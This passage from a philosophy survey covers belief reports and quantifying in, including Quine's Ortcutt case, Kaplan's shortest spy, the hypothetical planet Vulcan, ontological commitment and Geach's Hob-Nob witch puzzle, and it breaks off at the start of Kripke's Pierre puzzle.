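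Salmon also argues, without relying on a special theory of names, that the ordinary sentence makes sense. His example is the open sentence "In 1978, x was a Republican". When Salmon wrote the paper in 1990, "George Bush" and "the United States President" referred to the same man. The sentence is true with "George Bush" in place of x but false with "the United States President", because the president in 1978 was Jimmy Carter, a Democrat. It still makes sense to ask whether Bush himself was a Republican in 1978. A variable can therefore make sense in a position where swapping two terms for the same person changes whether the sentence is true. On Russell's theory, when x stands for Ortcutt, "x is a spy" expresses a proposition that has Ortcutt himself as a part, and Ralph either believes that proposition or doesn't.

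So Quine's charge of nonsense seems too strong. But even if relational reports make sense, we still need to know what must be true of Ralph for one to hold, and most of the later argument is about that.

### A relation among three things

Quine briefly considered giving "believes" two senses. In one, belief follows Ralph's words and quantifying in is banned. In the other, quantifying in is allowed, and Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy in spite of his denial. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, calls these opaque and transparent belief, and shows that a sense of "believes" in which every position is transparent would be a disaster. For any sentence p, let δp be the number 1 if p is true and 0 if p is false. Suppose that Tom believes, truly, that Cicero denounced Catiline, and that Tom is enough of a logician to believe p exactly when he believes that δp = 1. Then:

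1. Tom believes that δ(Cicero denounced Catiline) = 1.
2. Everest is higher than K2, so δ(Everest is higher than K2) = δ(Cicero denounced Catiline), since both are 1.
3. By substitution, Tom believes that δ(Everest is higher than K2) = 1.
4. So Tom believes that Everest is higher than K2.

The argument works for any truth, not just the one about Everest, so it implies that Tom believes every truth. If he also has one false belief, the same reasoning implies that he believes every falsehood, and therefore everything.

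The ascriber therefore has to choose which positions are transparent, and Quine's repair of 1956 makes the choice visible. It keeps one sense of "believes", the one that follows Ralph's words, but lets the verb relate different numbers of things. It can relate a believer to a proposition. It can also relate a believer, an attribute (a property, such as being a spy) and an object:

Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy.

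Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of Ortcutt.

The expression "z(z is a spy)" names the attribute of being a spy. Positions inside that name are opaque, but the position after "of" is transparent, so a quantifier can reach it without crossing into anything opaque:

∃x (Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of x)

Quine now writes "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy" as "∃x (Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of x)". He writes the claim that Ernest is pursuing the circus lion as "∃x (x is a lion ∧ Ernest strives z(Ernest finds z) of x)". A belief can also be about two objects, as when Tom believes yz(y denounced z) of Cicero and Catiline. "Someone believes he is Napoleon" becomes "∃w (w believes y(y = Napoleon) of w)".

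The table gives Quine's verdicts on the sentences about Ralph, with the numbers they have in the 1956 paper.

| No. | Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy) | nonsense |
| 8 | Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy) | true |
| 12 | Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy | true |
| 13 | Ralph does not believe that the man at the beach is a spy | true |
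| 14 | Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy | false |
| 15 | Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of Ortcutt | true |
| 17 | ∃x (Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of x) | true |
| 20 | Ralph believes that the man at the beach is not a spy | true |
| 21 | Ralph believes z(z is not a spy) of the man at the beach | true |
| 22 | Ralph believes z(z is not a spy) of Ortcutt | true |
| 23 | Ralph believes z(z both is and is not a spy) of Ortcutt | does not follow |

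Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine refuses to combine these into a belief that Ortcutt both is and is not a spy, even though the two reports sound contradictory. Ralph never put the two attributes together, because he thought he had two different men in mind. The relational reports leave out how he was thinking of Ortcutt each time, so we can't tell from them whether he could have noticed the conflict.

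The notation needs care when a belief involves the same person twice. Salmon gives an example from later work by the philosopher David Kaplan. Suppose Ralph thinks the man in the brown hat is taller than the one he saw at the beach. Both men are Ortcutt, so Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is taller than he. If we write this with a single attribute, Ralph believes z(z is taller than z) of Ortcutt, meaning that he is taller than himself, which would be insane. Kaplan instead uses the relation and mentions Ortcutt twice, so that Ralph believes yz(y is taller than z) of Ortcutt and Ortcutt.

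### Attributes, classes and sentences

Quine called propositions and attributes "creatures of darkness" and wanted to get rid of them. Classes are the obvious replacement for attributes because they have a clear standard of identity: two classes are the same if they have the same members. But using classes would give a unicorn hunter and a griffin hunter the same aim, even though someone can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins. On Quine's analysis, the unicorn hunter strives y(y finds a unicorn) of himself, and the griffin hunter strives y(y finds a griffin) of himself. Nobody finds a unicorn or a griffin, so the two classes of finders are the same empty class.

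*Word and Object* gives an argument that doesn't rely on empty classes. Suppose Ralph has no opinion about whether Ortcutt plays chess. Elementary logic is still enough for him to believe of Ortcutt that he plays chess or is Ortcutt. If Ortcutt does play chess, then the class of chess players and the class of things that play chess or are Ortcutt have the same members, so they are the same class. If we replaced attributes with classes, Ralph would therefore both have and lack the same belief.

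Attributes avoid these results because two attributes can differ while their classes are the same. The usual view was that attributes are identical if the sentences that express them are logically equivalent. But Quine had proved that, given standard logical machinery, if logical equivalence is enough to make attributes identical, then having the same instances is also enough, which removes the advantage of attributes over classes.

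He therefore suggested replacing propositions with sentences. "w believes that there are unicorns" becomes "w believes-true 'There are unicorns'", and "Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of Ortcutt" becomes "Ralph believes 'y is a spy' satisfied by Ortcutt". The believer need not understand the sentence, or any language; Quine was willing to describe a mouse's fear this way. But the same string of letters might mean different things in two languages, so the report must also name the language, as in "w believes-true S in L".

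The American logician Alonzo Church objected that this changes the meaning of the report. Compare two English sentences:

- w believes that there are unicorns.
- w believes the proposition that "There are unicorns" expresses in English.

If we translate both sentences into German and leave the quoted English words as they are, a German reader who knows no English learns from the first translation what w believes, but from the second only that w believes whatever some foreign words mean. Since good translations preserve meaning, the English originals must also differ in meaning.

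Quine replied that he had never promised sameness of meaning, only that the two kinds of report agree in truth value. His doubts about sameness of meaning were among his reasons for giving up propositions. Someone who shares those doubts can give this reply, but it gives other readers little reason to accept the replacement. Quine worried more about bringing in languages at all, because it is unclear when we have one language and when two. In *Word and Object* he preferred to mention a speaker instead, so that Tom believes-true a sentence in my sense of it.

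### Exportation and the shortest spy

How do we get from the things Ralph would say to a belief about Ortcutt himself? Quine used exportation, the step that moves a term out of the that-clause:

Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy.

So Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of the man in the brown hat.

Because the position after "of" is transparent, we can then put "Ortcutt" there. Quine thought that exportation was valid in general, and he needed some step of this kind to get his verdicts. Crawford finds it puzzling that he could accept it. According to Quine, the premise is not about Ortcutt, so it is hard to see how it could imply a conclusion that relates Ralph to him.

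Crawford's solution, taken from the philosopher Brian Loar, is to mention the object from the start. The premise becomes "Ralph believes z(z is the man in the brown hat ∧ z is a spy) of Ortcutt". The description inside the attribute records how Ralph thinks of the man, so we can't swap it for another description of him, and "Ortcutt" at the end records whom the belief concerns. We now only need to drop half of the conjunction instead of exporting anything.

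A different objection became better known. Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, asks us to suppose that Ralph, like most people, believes that there are spies, and also believes that no two of them are exactly the same height. Then:

1. Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy.
2. There is in fact one shortest spy.
3. By exportation, Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of the shortest spy.
4. By existential generalisation, ∃x (Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of x).

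So there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. But Ralph has no suspect, and his belief would not interest the FBI. Quine had called the difference between the notional and relational reports "vast", and exportation erases it for anyone who thinks that spies differ in height. The assumption about height is unnecessary. No two people are born at exactly the same time and place, so the argument could instead order spies by when and where they were born and use the first one.

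Accepting Russell's propositions does not solve this problem. Salmon accepts them in *Three Perspectives on Quantifying In*, but he still has to explain why Ralph can believe such a proposition about Ortcutt by thinking of him as the man in the brown hat, but can't believe one about the shortest spy just by thinking of that person as the shortest spy.

### Names that put someone in mind

Kaplan wanted to define relational belief rather than take it as basic. He followed Frege in holding that words inside a that-clause stand for something other than their usual reference, and for simplicity he let them stand for themselves. His first attempt at a definition was this, where α ranges over names (including descriptions) and ⌜α is a spy⌝ is the sentence we get by writing α in front of "is a spy":

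∃α (α denotes Ortcutt ∧ Ralph believes ⌜α is a spy⌝)

This explains why Ralph's opposed beliefs don't combine. "The man in the brown hat" makes it true that he believes Ortcutt to be a spy, and "the man seen at the beach" makes it true that he believes Ortcutt not to be one. To contradict himself, Ralph would have to hold both beliefs under a single name. But the definition also makes exportation valid, so if Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy, it follows that he believes this of a particular person. Every English speaker has the phrase "the shortest spy", and Kaplan thought the trouble was that Ralph plays no part in the relation between that phrase and the person it denotes.

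He therefore replaced it with a relation that involves the believer. A name α represents x to Ralph, written R(α, x, Ralph), if it meets three conditions:

- α denotes x.
- α is a name *of* x for Ralph.
- α is sufficiently vivid.

Kaplan explains the condition about being "of" someone by comparing names with pictures. A photograph of one twin may look just like the other twin, but it is a photograph of the one who stood in front of the camera. A police artist's sketch, based on what witnesses say, is a sketch of the criminal even if it looks nothing like him. If the artist works from a poem about Santa Claus, the sketch is of nobody, even if people dress up to match it. A picture is of the person who played the right part in the chain of causes that led to it. In the same way, "John Smith" may be a name of one man for Ralph and of another for his friend Fred, depending on how each of them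 learned the name.

Vividness depends only on what is in Ralph's mind. A vivid name is the whole collection of images, names and partial descriptions that he uses to think of someone who has a major role in his picture of the world. He need not be able to find the person, or to recognise him every time. A historian may have a more vivid name for Julius Caesar than for her neighbour. Vividness comes in degrees, and partly depends on what we are interested in.

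Kaplan's final account of "Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy" is:

∃α (R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ Ralph believes ⌜α is a spy⌝)

The table applies the conditions to several names. "Newman 1" is Kaplan's name for the first child to be born in the twenty-second century.

| Name and believer | Denotes someone? | Of that person for the believer? | Vivid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the man in the brown hat", for Ralph | yes, Ortcutt | yes, Ralph saw him | doubtful |
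| "the shortest spy", for Ralph | yes | no | no |
| "Newman 1", for anyone alive in 1968 | yes, if there is such a child | no | no |
| "the murderer", for Sherlock Holmes, who has just seen the victim | yes | yes, through the murderer's effect on the victim | not yet |

Kaplan requires vividness because of the Holmes case. Without that requirement, Holmes would count as believing someone to be the murderer as soon as he had seen a body. Kaplan thought that "There is someone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer" should be a sign that an arrest is coming. As evidence builds up, Holmes's description may become vivid enough to make that sentence true.

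Ralph may not meet the vividness requirement, though, because a few glimpses of a man in a hat give him little conception of Ortcutt. Kaplan admits that one might quibble about whether Ralph's names for Ortcutt are vivid. Salmon thinks they obviously aren't, so by Kaplan's own standard Ralph does not believe Ortcutt to be a spy. Since the story began as a clear example of someone who suspects a particular person, Salmon proposes to drop vividness and keep the causal condition.

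According to Salmon, Kaplan confused believing of someone that he is the murderer with having an opinion about who the murderer is. A witness to a theft may pick the thief out of a police line-up without realising that he is the longest-serving member of the House of Representatives. She believes of that man that he is the thief, but may have no idea who the thief is. Similarly, Holmes can examine the scene and conclude that the murderer is an elderly bachelor who is fond of pasta and owns a sheepdog. He already has beliefs about the murderer, though he can't yet name a suspect.

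This seems to be the better account of both cases. The causal condition is enough to exclude the shortest spy, and without the vividness condition Ralph keeps his belief about Ortcutt. Robin Jeshion has argued for roughly the opposite change, keeping vividness and dropping the causal link. Salmon replies that Ralph would then have no belief about Ortcutt, while anyone who made the description rich enough would have beliefs about the shortest spy. Kaplan later gave up his analysis altogether.

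Crawford denies that a special connection is required. He imagines that a circus has hired Ernest to recapture its escaped lions. Ernest has never been near them and couldn't tell them from other lions, but his hunt is relational because he will earn his fee only by catching those lions. Or suppose that Ralph overhears part of a conversation and concludes that the man in T. S. Eliot's poem "Mr. Apollinax" believed that mathematics is part of logic. If the poem is about Bertrand Russell, Ralph believes this of Russell, though he may not know who Russell is.

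These examples show that relational attitudes don't require much acquaintance. But Ernest's employers connect him with the object of his attitude, and the people in the bar connect Ralph with the object of his, while nothing connects Ralph with the shortest spy. Crawford goes further and lets any description that fits something relate the thinker to that thing. That seems to imply that Ralph believes of the shortest spy that he or she is a spy, and it is hard to reconcile with Quine's remark that most of us believe that there are spies without believing of anyone in particular that they are one.

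### When Ralph suspends judgement

Kaplan also had an argument for mentioning names that does not depend on vividness. Suppose Ralph no longer believes that the man at the beach is not a spy, but doesn't believe that he is one either. He is still sure that the man in the brown hat is a spy. We might naturally report his new state of mind by saying "Ralph does not believe Ortcutt to be a spy". But Ralph does believe Ortcutt to be a spy, because Ortcutt is also the man in the brown hat, so we have contradicted ourselves.

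Kaplan's analysis offers two places for the negation:

∃α (R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ ¬(Ralph believes ⌜α is a spy⌝))

¬∃α (R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ Ralph believes ⌜α is a spy⌝)

With the negation inside, the formula means that some name represents Ortcutt to Ralph and Ralph doesn't believe the sentence formed with it. This is true because of the name "the man seen at the beach". With the negation outside, the formula means that there is no name under which Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, which is false. Quine's three-place relation doesn't include names, so it can express only the false claim.

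Crawford replies that Quine can report the doubt by putting the description into the attribute:

- Ralph believes z(z is the man at the beach) of Ortcutt.
- Ralph does not believe z(z is the man at the beach ∧ z is a spy) of Ortcutt.
- Ralph does not believe z(z is the man at the beach ∧ z is not a spy) of Ortcutt.

All three are consistent with his believing z(z is the man in the brown hat ∧ z is a spy) of Ortcutt, and so with his believing Ortcutt to be a spy. Crawford thinks Kaplan was wrong to assume that the plain report "Ralph does not believe Ortcutt to be a spy" becomes true when Ralph's doubts begin. On his account, it merely seems true because the longer report about the man at the beach is true. Crawford decides which of the longer reports are true by using a strengthened form of disquotation, on which someone who understands a sentence believes what it expresses if and only if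 he believes that the sentence is true.

This reply shows that we can allow for suspended judgement without defining relational belief in terms of names. We still need to refer to the believer's way of thinking, because we can report the doubt only by mentioning the man at the beach. Crawford also generalises over ways of thinking of an object, and admits that Quine would probably not approve.

### "Knowing who" and the strictest notation

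Arguments like the one about the shortest spy persuaded Quine that exportation is not valid in general. In *Intensions revisited* (1977), he allowed the step only with an extra premise. As Salmon explains, to export "the shortest spy" we must add that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be the shortest spy. That premise blocks the unwanted conclusion, but it is a relational report, so we can't use it to explain what relational belief is. Quine also expressed the requirement by saying that Ralph must know who the shortest spy is.

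But what counts as knowing who someone is depends on what we want to know. In a passage that Crawford quotes, Quine observes that sometimes "we see the face and want the name; sometimes the reverse", and that at other times we want to know the person's role in the community. He concludes that the notion is "empty" apart from such a context. If relational belief requires knowing who someone is, then it too has no fixed meaning apart from a context, and whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy depends on who is asking and why. Salmon would reject this conclusion, since he denies that a belief about someone requires any opinion about who that person is.

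Quine had already come to a similar view of all reports of propositional attitudes. *Word and Object* starts from indirect quotation, as in "She said that the road was closed". How far the reporter's words may depart from hers depends on why we are quoting her, so the same report can be true on one occasion and false on another. The problem is worse for belief reports, because there is usually no original utterance to compare them with. Quine thought that in many cases we cannot say whether such a report is true, even when we know all the circumstances.

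Quine also considered denying that belief is a relation to anything. "Believes that Cicero denounced Catiline" would then be one long predicate that applies to Tom, and "that Cicero denounced Catiline" would not name an object. We could no longer say that Paul believes something that Elmer does not, since there would be no things believed for "something" to range over. Quine was prepared to accept this, but he pointed out that removing the objects of belief does not make belief reports any more precise.

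Quine applied a double standard. In the strictest notation, meant for describing what the world is ultimately like, he left out the propositional attitudes and kept only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms. For other purposes he went on speaking of propositional attitudes, and expected everyone else to do the same. People forget a speaker's exact words and remember just enough for an indirect report, so he concluded that "indirect quotation is here to stay", and he thought the same of talk about belief.

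## The planet Vulcan and Hob's witch: beliefs about what does not exist

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier confirmed that Mercury was not moving quite as Newton's laws predicted. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun shifts forward a little on each circuit, faster than the pull of the known planets can explain. The excess is 43 arcseconds per century on modern figures, so it takes more than eight thousand years to add up to one degree. Le Verrier concluded that either a planet about the size of Mercury or a belt of asteroids lay between Mercury and the Sun. He had reason to trust this kind of inference, because in 1846 he had predicted Neptune's existence from disturbances in the orbit of Uranus.

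That December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to Le Verrier about a small black dot he had seen crossing the Sun on 26 March. He had timed it with an old clock and the pendulum he used to take patients' pulses. Le Verrier went to question him, and on 2 January 1860 Le Verrier announced the discovery of a planet, which he called Vulcan. He calculated that it circled the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours at a distance of 21 million kilometres. The astronomer Emmanuel Liais, who had been studying the Sun from Brazil at the same moment with a better telescope, denied that anything had crossed it. More sightings followed, but the transits Le Verrier predicted did not occur. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the whole 43 arcseconds by the curvature of spacetime near the Sun, so Vulcan was no longer needed to explain them.

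Compare two reports:

- Le Verrier believed that Vulcan was causing the excess.
- There is something that Le Verrier believed to be causing the excess.

The first is true. The second, on its plain reading, is false, because nothing that exists is the thing he blamed. (If the reports said "disturbing Mercury", the second would be true, because Le Verrier knew that Venus disturbs Mercury.) Existential generalisation would let us infer the second report from the first. Ralph's case was difficult because he had two ways of thinking of one man, whereas Le Verrier had a way of thinking of a planet that did not exist.

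Whether the second report is true depends on the facts about the sightings. If Lescarbault's dot was a sunspot, then Le Verrier believed of that sunspot that it was the planet he was looking for. During the eclipse of 1878, the American astronomer James Watson reported seeing a planet near the Sun, and his rival C. H. F. Peters argued that Watson had mistaken a known star for one. If Peters was right, Watson believed of a star that it was a planet inside Mercury's orbit. A reader could not learn this from the report "Watson believed that he had seen Vulcan."

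### Names without bearers

"Vulcan does not exist" is true, but standard first-order logic can't express this truth using a name for Vulcan. Let v be such a name. Everything is identical to itself, so v = v. Existential generalisation then gives ∃x (x = v), which means that Vulcan exists. The textbook rule that every name must refer to something blocks this proof by excluding v, but then we can't use v to deny that Vulcan exists.

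Quine used the name "Plato's beard" for an old form of this difficulty, the argument that what does not exist must exist in some sense, or there would be nothing for us to deny. Denisova (2012) reviews his answers in *Ontological Commitment of Natural Language Semantics*. Quine's invented opponent McX suggests that Pegasus, the winged horse, exists as an idea in people's minds. Quine replies that nobody confuses the Parthenon with the idea of the Parthenon, and that we should not confuse Pegasus with the idea of Pegasus either. Le Verrier certainly had an idea of a planet, but he believed that the planet itself, not his idea of it, was pulling on Mercury.

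Quine's own remedy is to turn names into predicates. Let V(x) mean "x is Vulcan" and C(x) mean "x is causing the excess". We can then deny that Vulcan exists by writing ¬∃x V(x), and report Le Verrier's belief without using any name for the planet:

Le Verrier believed that ∃x (V(x) ∧ C(x))

Free logic keeps the names and restricts the rule instead. It allows existential generalisation only with an extra premise:

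From F(a) and ∃x (x = a), infer ∃x F(x).

The proof that Vulcan exists now fails, because it would need its own conclusion as a premise. But this restriction isn't enough for belief reports. Kaplan's shortest spy does exist, so the restricted rule would still let us wrongly conclude that Ralph has a suspect. Existential generalisation can fail because a name has no bearer or because it stands in an opaque position, and free logic deals only with the first problem.

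Followers of the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong keep the rule but deny that "there is" implies existence. On their view, there are things that do not exist, and Vulcan is one of them. Quine claimed not to understand this. He offered to give up the word "exist" to them and use only "is" himself, because he thought that anyone who quantifies over a thing has accepted it, whichever verb they use.

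### What a theory is committed to

That view of quantifiers is the basis of Quine's criterion of ontological commitment, which he summed up as "to be is to be the value of a variable". Under this criterion, a theory is committed to the entities its bound variables must be able to refer to if the theory is to be true. A theory that includes ∃x Elephant(x) is committed to elephants, because it can't be true unless at least one value of x is an elephant. It is not committed to any particular elephant, since any elephant would make that sentence true. The criterion applies to people only through the theories they accept.

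"Is committed to" looks like a verb for a relation, as "caught" is, but it may not be one. Suppose a critic objects that a theory is committed to unicorns. If this reports a relation between the theory and unicorns, it can be true only if unicorns exist, so the critic has endorsed what she meant to reject. She might say that the relation is to the kind *unicorn*, which could perhaps exist without any members. But then she can't describe anyone's commitments without accepting that kinds exist, which many philosophers deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* traces this problem to papers by Richard Cartwright (1954) and by Israel Scheffler and Noam Chomsky (1958), and takes it to suggest that commitment may not be a relation.

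Substitution fails as well. "Unicorn" and "centaur" are true of exactly the same things, namely none, yet a theory can be committed to unicorns without being committed to centaurs. So the position after "is committed to" is opaque, like the positions inside a that-clause. This was awkward for Quine, who wanted to explain commitment entirely in terms of what words refer to. A version of the criterion that keeps to his terms would be:

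A theory is committed to Ks if and only if its variables must range over at least one K for the theory to be true.

No collection of existing things makes ∃x Unicorn(x) true, so it is trivially true that every collection that does so contains a centaur, or a planet inside Mercury's orbit, or anything else we care to mention. Under this criterion, every false theory of this simple form would therefore be committed to everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ontological Commitment* records that Cartwright, Scheffler and Chomsky had shown by 1958 that versions of this kind fail. We could apply the criterion only to true theories, but then it would not help us choose a theory, because we would have to know which ones were true before we could compare their commitments.

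There are two main repairs. The linguistic version, which resembles one that Scheffler and Chomsky discussed, looks at the theory's sentences:

A theory is committed to Ks if and only if it logically entails the sentence "∃x K(x)".

This test separates unicorns from centaurs, since neither sentence entails the other, and the critic who uses it need only believe that sentences exist. But logical entailment ignores what the predicates mean. By this test, a theory that includes "There are elephants" has no commitment to animals unless it also includes "All elephants are animals". Worse, the test covers every interpretation of the word "elephant", so whether a theory passes it has nothing to do with elephants.

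The modal version uses possible worlds instead:

A theory is committed to Ks if and only if every possible world in which the theory is true contains at least one K.

On this account too, a theory can be committed to unicorns without being committed to centaurs, and a theory committed to elephants is also committed to animals. But many philosophers think that numbers exist in every world if they exist at all. If they do exist, every theory is committed to them, even one that deals only with elephants. We can avoid this by counting a theory as committed to Ks only if there is a K in every part of a world that is enough to make the theory true. A part that contains only elephants is enough for the elephant theory, so that theory is no longer committed to numbers. Another problem remains, because if Hesperus is Phosphorus in every world where it exists, a theory on which Hesperus exists and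 Phosphorus does not is still committed to Phosphorus.

Some defenders of the modal version accept that result. They distinguish what has to exist for a theory to be true from what someone who holds the theory believes to exist. On this view, an ideally rational person could accept a theory without being able to work out its commitments, which makes commitments less useful for choosing between theories. The distinction is still useful for belief reports, because it seems right that Ruth, who knows no astronomy, can be wrong about what her beliefs require.

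We can learn from a belief report what would have to exist if the believer were right, but not whether it does exist. Le Verrier believed in Vulcan, and there is no such planet. Even when the believer is right, the report does not settle which existing thing the belief is about. Before Le Verrier heard from Lescarbault, his theory required some body or bodies inside Mercury's orbit, and many different arrangements of matter would have satisfied it. Astronomers call any asteroids that may orbit there "vulcanoids", though they have found none. If they did find one, we could not tell from the report that Le Verrier believed in Vulcan whether this was the thing he had believed in.

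### Hob, Nob and the same witch

Two people can apparently share a belief about something that does not exist. Other astronomers took up Le Verrier's planet, argued about its orbit and looked for it during eclipses, and it is natural to say that they were all looking for the same planet. The British philosopher Peter Geach, in *Intentional identity* (1967), showed how hard it is to put such a claim into logical notation. His example, in slightly plainer words, is:

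Hob thinks that a witch has made Bob's mare ill, and Nob wonders whether she (the same witch) killed Cob's sow.

Suppose a local newspaper has reported that a witch is at large. Hob and Nob both read the story and believe it. Hob blames the witch for the mare's illness, and Nob blames her for the sow's. They have never met, and neither knows about the other animal. There are no witches, and both animals fell ill from natural causes, yet Geach's sentence still seems true.

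"A witch" calls for an existential quantifier, and "she" for a variable that it binds. Let W(x) mean "x is a witch", M(x) "x made Bob's mare ill" and S(x) "x killed Cob's sow". The table shows the quantifier in each place. Van Rooij (2021) discusses all four formulas in *Intentional identity*, a survey of the problem.

| Formula | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Hob thinks that ∃x (W(x) ∧ M(x)), and Nob wonders whether S(x) | The last x is outside the reach of the quantifier, so it has no value |
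| Hob thinks that ∃x (W(x) ∧ M(x) ∧ Nob wonders whether S(x)) | Hob now has a belief about what Nob is wondering, but he has never heard of Nob |
| ∃x (W(x) ∧ Hob thinks that M(x) ∧ Nob wonders whether S(x)) | It is true only if there is a witch |
| ∃x (Hob thinks that (W(x) ∧ M(x)) ∧ Nob wonders whether S(x)) | It is true only if there is someone or something that Hob takes for a witch, but he suspects nobody he has come across |

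We can't do without the second variable by treating "she" as short for "the witch who made Bob's mare ill". Nob would then be wondering whether the witch who made Bob's mare ill killed Cob's sow, but he knows nothing about the mare. A Fregean could say that both men's thoughts contain the same sense, perhaps that of "Maggoty Meg", but Hob may think of the witch as Maggoty Meg while Nob thinks of her as the Wicked Witch of the West. The Fregean would then have to say that the two senses present the same thing, although neither presents anything.

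### Mythical witches

Salmon (2015), in *The Philosopher's Stone and Other Mythical Objects*, argues that there is something for the quantifier to range over after all. When people believe a false theory, he holds, they create objects without meaning to. Vulcan is one of these. It is a real object, but it is abstract and has no place in space, and it is no more a planet than a toy duck is a duck. The newspaper story created a mythical witch in the same way, and Geach's sentence means:

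∃x (x is a real or mythical witch ∧ Hob thinks that M(x) ∧ Nob wonders whether S(x))

On this view, "There is something that Le Verrier believed to be causing the excess" is true. Salmon can also keep his simple view of names, because the view gives "Vulcan" a bearer. His evidence for such objects is the way we count hypotheses. Astronomers once hypothesised a planet between Mercury and the Sun, but (in his example) never one between Mercury and Venus, and he thinks we can't draw this contrast without accepting that there are hypothetical planets.

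The obvious objection is that Le Verrier never took an abstract object for a huge ball of rock. Salmon agrees if this is a notional report, but he thinks it is false as a relational report, because Le Verrier believed of an abstract object that it was a planet, much as Ralph believed of a pillar of the community that he was a spy. Kripke would have disagreed. He accepted that mythical objects exist but gave "Vulcan" two uses. When Le Verrier used the name, it referred to nothing, and it came to refer to the mythical planet only later, when people knew the theory was false. This account avoids the objection, but Salmon replies that it leaves Kripke unable to say what Le Verrier believed. It also means that Hob's and Nob's thoughts are not about any object that a quantifier outside the belief reports could range over.

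David Braun, who also believes in mythical objects, points out that Geach's sentence contains the word "witch", not "mythical witch". Salmon answers that "witch" may be ambiguous. *Forbes* magazine can call David Copperfield the most commercially successful magician in history without endorsing the supernatural, and perhaps "witch" can also cover supposed witches. Braun replies that "There are witches" would then have a true reading and "Every witch is a witch" a false one. Salmon accepts both results. If "witch" is not ambiguous after all, his fallback is that Geach's sentence is literally false but speakers use it to convey something true.

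Alward (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Mythical Mythology*. The case is puzzling because the sentence could be true even if the particular witch in the newspaper, call her Meg, did not exist. The existence of other witches would not solve the puzzle, because Hob and Nob are not thinking about them. Alward argues that other mythical witches would not solve it either, and that by supplying an existing Meg, Salmon has changed the case into an ordinary one of two people thinking about one real thing. Salmon can reply that the newspaper story is bound to create a mythical Meg. But it is doubtful that Hob's word "Meg" would refer to her, because the use of the name brought her about, whereas an object usually helps to cause people's use of its name. Alward proposes that we can refer to mythical objects although they do not exist.

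Sandgren (2016), in *Cruel Intensions*, objects to all explanations that rely on special objects, whether mythical, merely possible or non-existent, because there are too many such objects and too few facts to determine which one a given belief is about. For London or Neptune, we can appeal to the object's place in the world and its effects on the believer. But a merely possible witch has no effects on Hob, and countless possible witches fit what he read.

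### A shared source

Another approach explains the common focus of Hob's and Nob's thoughts by where their beliefs came from. Both beliefs go back to one newspaper story. In other versions of the case, Hob tells Nob about the witch, and the conversation links their beliefs. The causal chain starts with somebody's mistake rather than a witch, so we need no mythical objects. For the newspaper case, this seems the simplest explanation.

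A causal account needs to specify which causal links count, though. If the newspaper had reported two witches, Hob might have blamed one and Nob the other, and their beliefs would have had the same source but a different focus. Or suppose two astronomers who have never heard of each other both infer from Mercury's orbit that there is a planet inside it. We might well say that they believe in the same planet. Their only shared source is Mercury's motion, and if that counts, it is hard to see what wouldn't. Van Rooij concludes from examples in the literature that a causal link isn't necessary, and that sometimes only the person making the report connects the two beliefs.

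Walter Edelberg found a further difficulty, which van Rooij presents through an example of Sandgren's. Hob and Nob are now partners in a witch-hunting business and investigate both animals together. Nob concludes that one witch attacked both. Hob concludes that one witch made the mare ill and a different witch killed the sow. Compare:

- Hob thinks that a witch made the mare ill, and Nob thinks that she killed the sow.
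- Nob thinks that a witch killed the sow, and Hob thinks that she made the mare ill.

The first sounds right and the second sounds wrong. But if both sentences mean that there is some object, of whatever sort, about which Hob thinks one thing and Nob thinks the other, they are equivalent, because the order of the two parts makes no difference. Sharing a source is also symmetrical, so it does not explain the contrast either. The rejected idea that "she" is short for a description does explain it, because Nob thinks that the witch who made the mare ill killed the sow, while Hob does not think that the witch who killed the sow made the mare ill. But that idea gave the wrong answer when Nob had never heard of the mare.

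Sandgren tries to explain both cases using the believers' own views about what it takes for a belief to be about a particular thing. Whether two beliefs have a common focus then depends on whose standard we apply, and the result can differ between Hob's standard and Nob's. This allows for the asymmetry without positing mythical objects or causal chains. But it also means that there is no single fact about whether Hob and Nob are thinking of the same witch, and that very different beliefs could count as being about one thing by someone's eccentric standards.

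## Pierre in London: from what someone says to what they believe

The case against swapping "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" relied on the principle of disquotation to infer Ruth's beliefs from the sentences she accepted and rejected. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) argued that this principle can cause the same trouble even when nobody swaps names.

His example is Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. From what he hears about a famous distant city called "Londres", he concludes, "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and rarely leaves that neighbourhood. Nobody there speaks French, so he learns English by talking to his neighbours, without translating. He learns that they call the city "London", and he comes to assent to "London is not pretty". He also still assents to "Londres est jolie", because he assumes that Londres is a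 different city. Does Pierre believe that London is pretty?

### When assent counts as belief

Kripke's argument uses three principles:

- Disquotation: if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then he or she believes that p.
- Strengthened disquotation: a normal English speaker who is not reticent is disposed to sincere, reflective assent to "p" if and only if he or she believes that p.
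- Translation: if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, any translation of it expresses a truth in the other language.

French speakers have their own version of disquotation, stated in French for French sentences. In every version, the sentence that replaces "p" must be unambiguous and contain no words like "you", whose reference changes with the occasion. The principle also yields only notional reports, so someone can assent to "The shortest spy is a spy" without suspecting anyone in particular.

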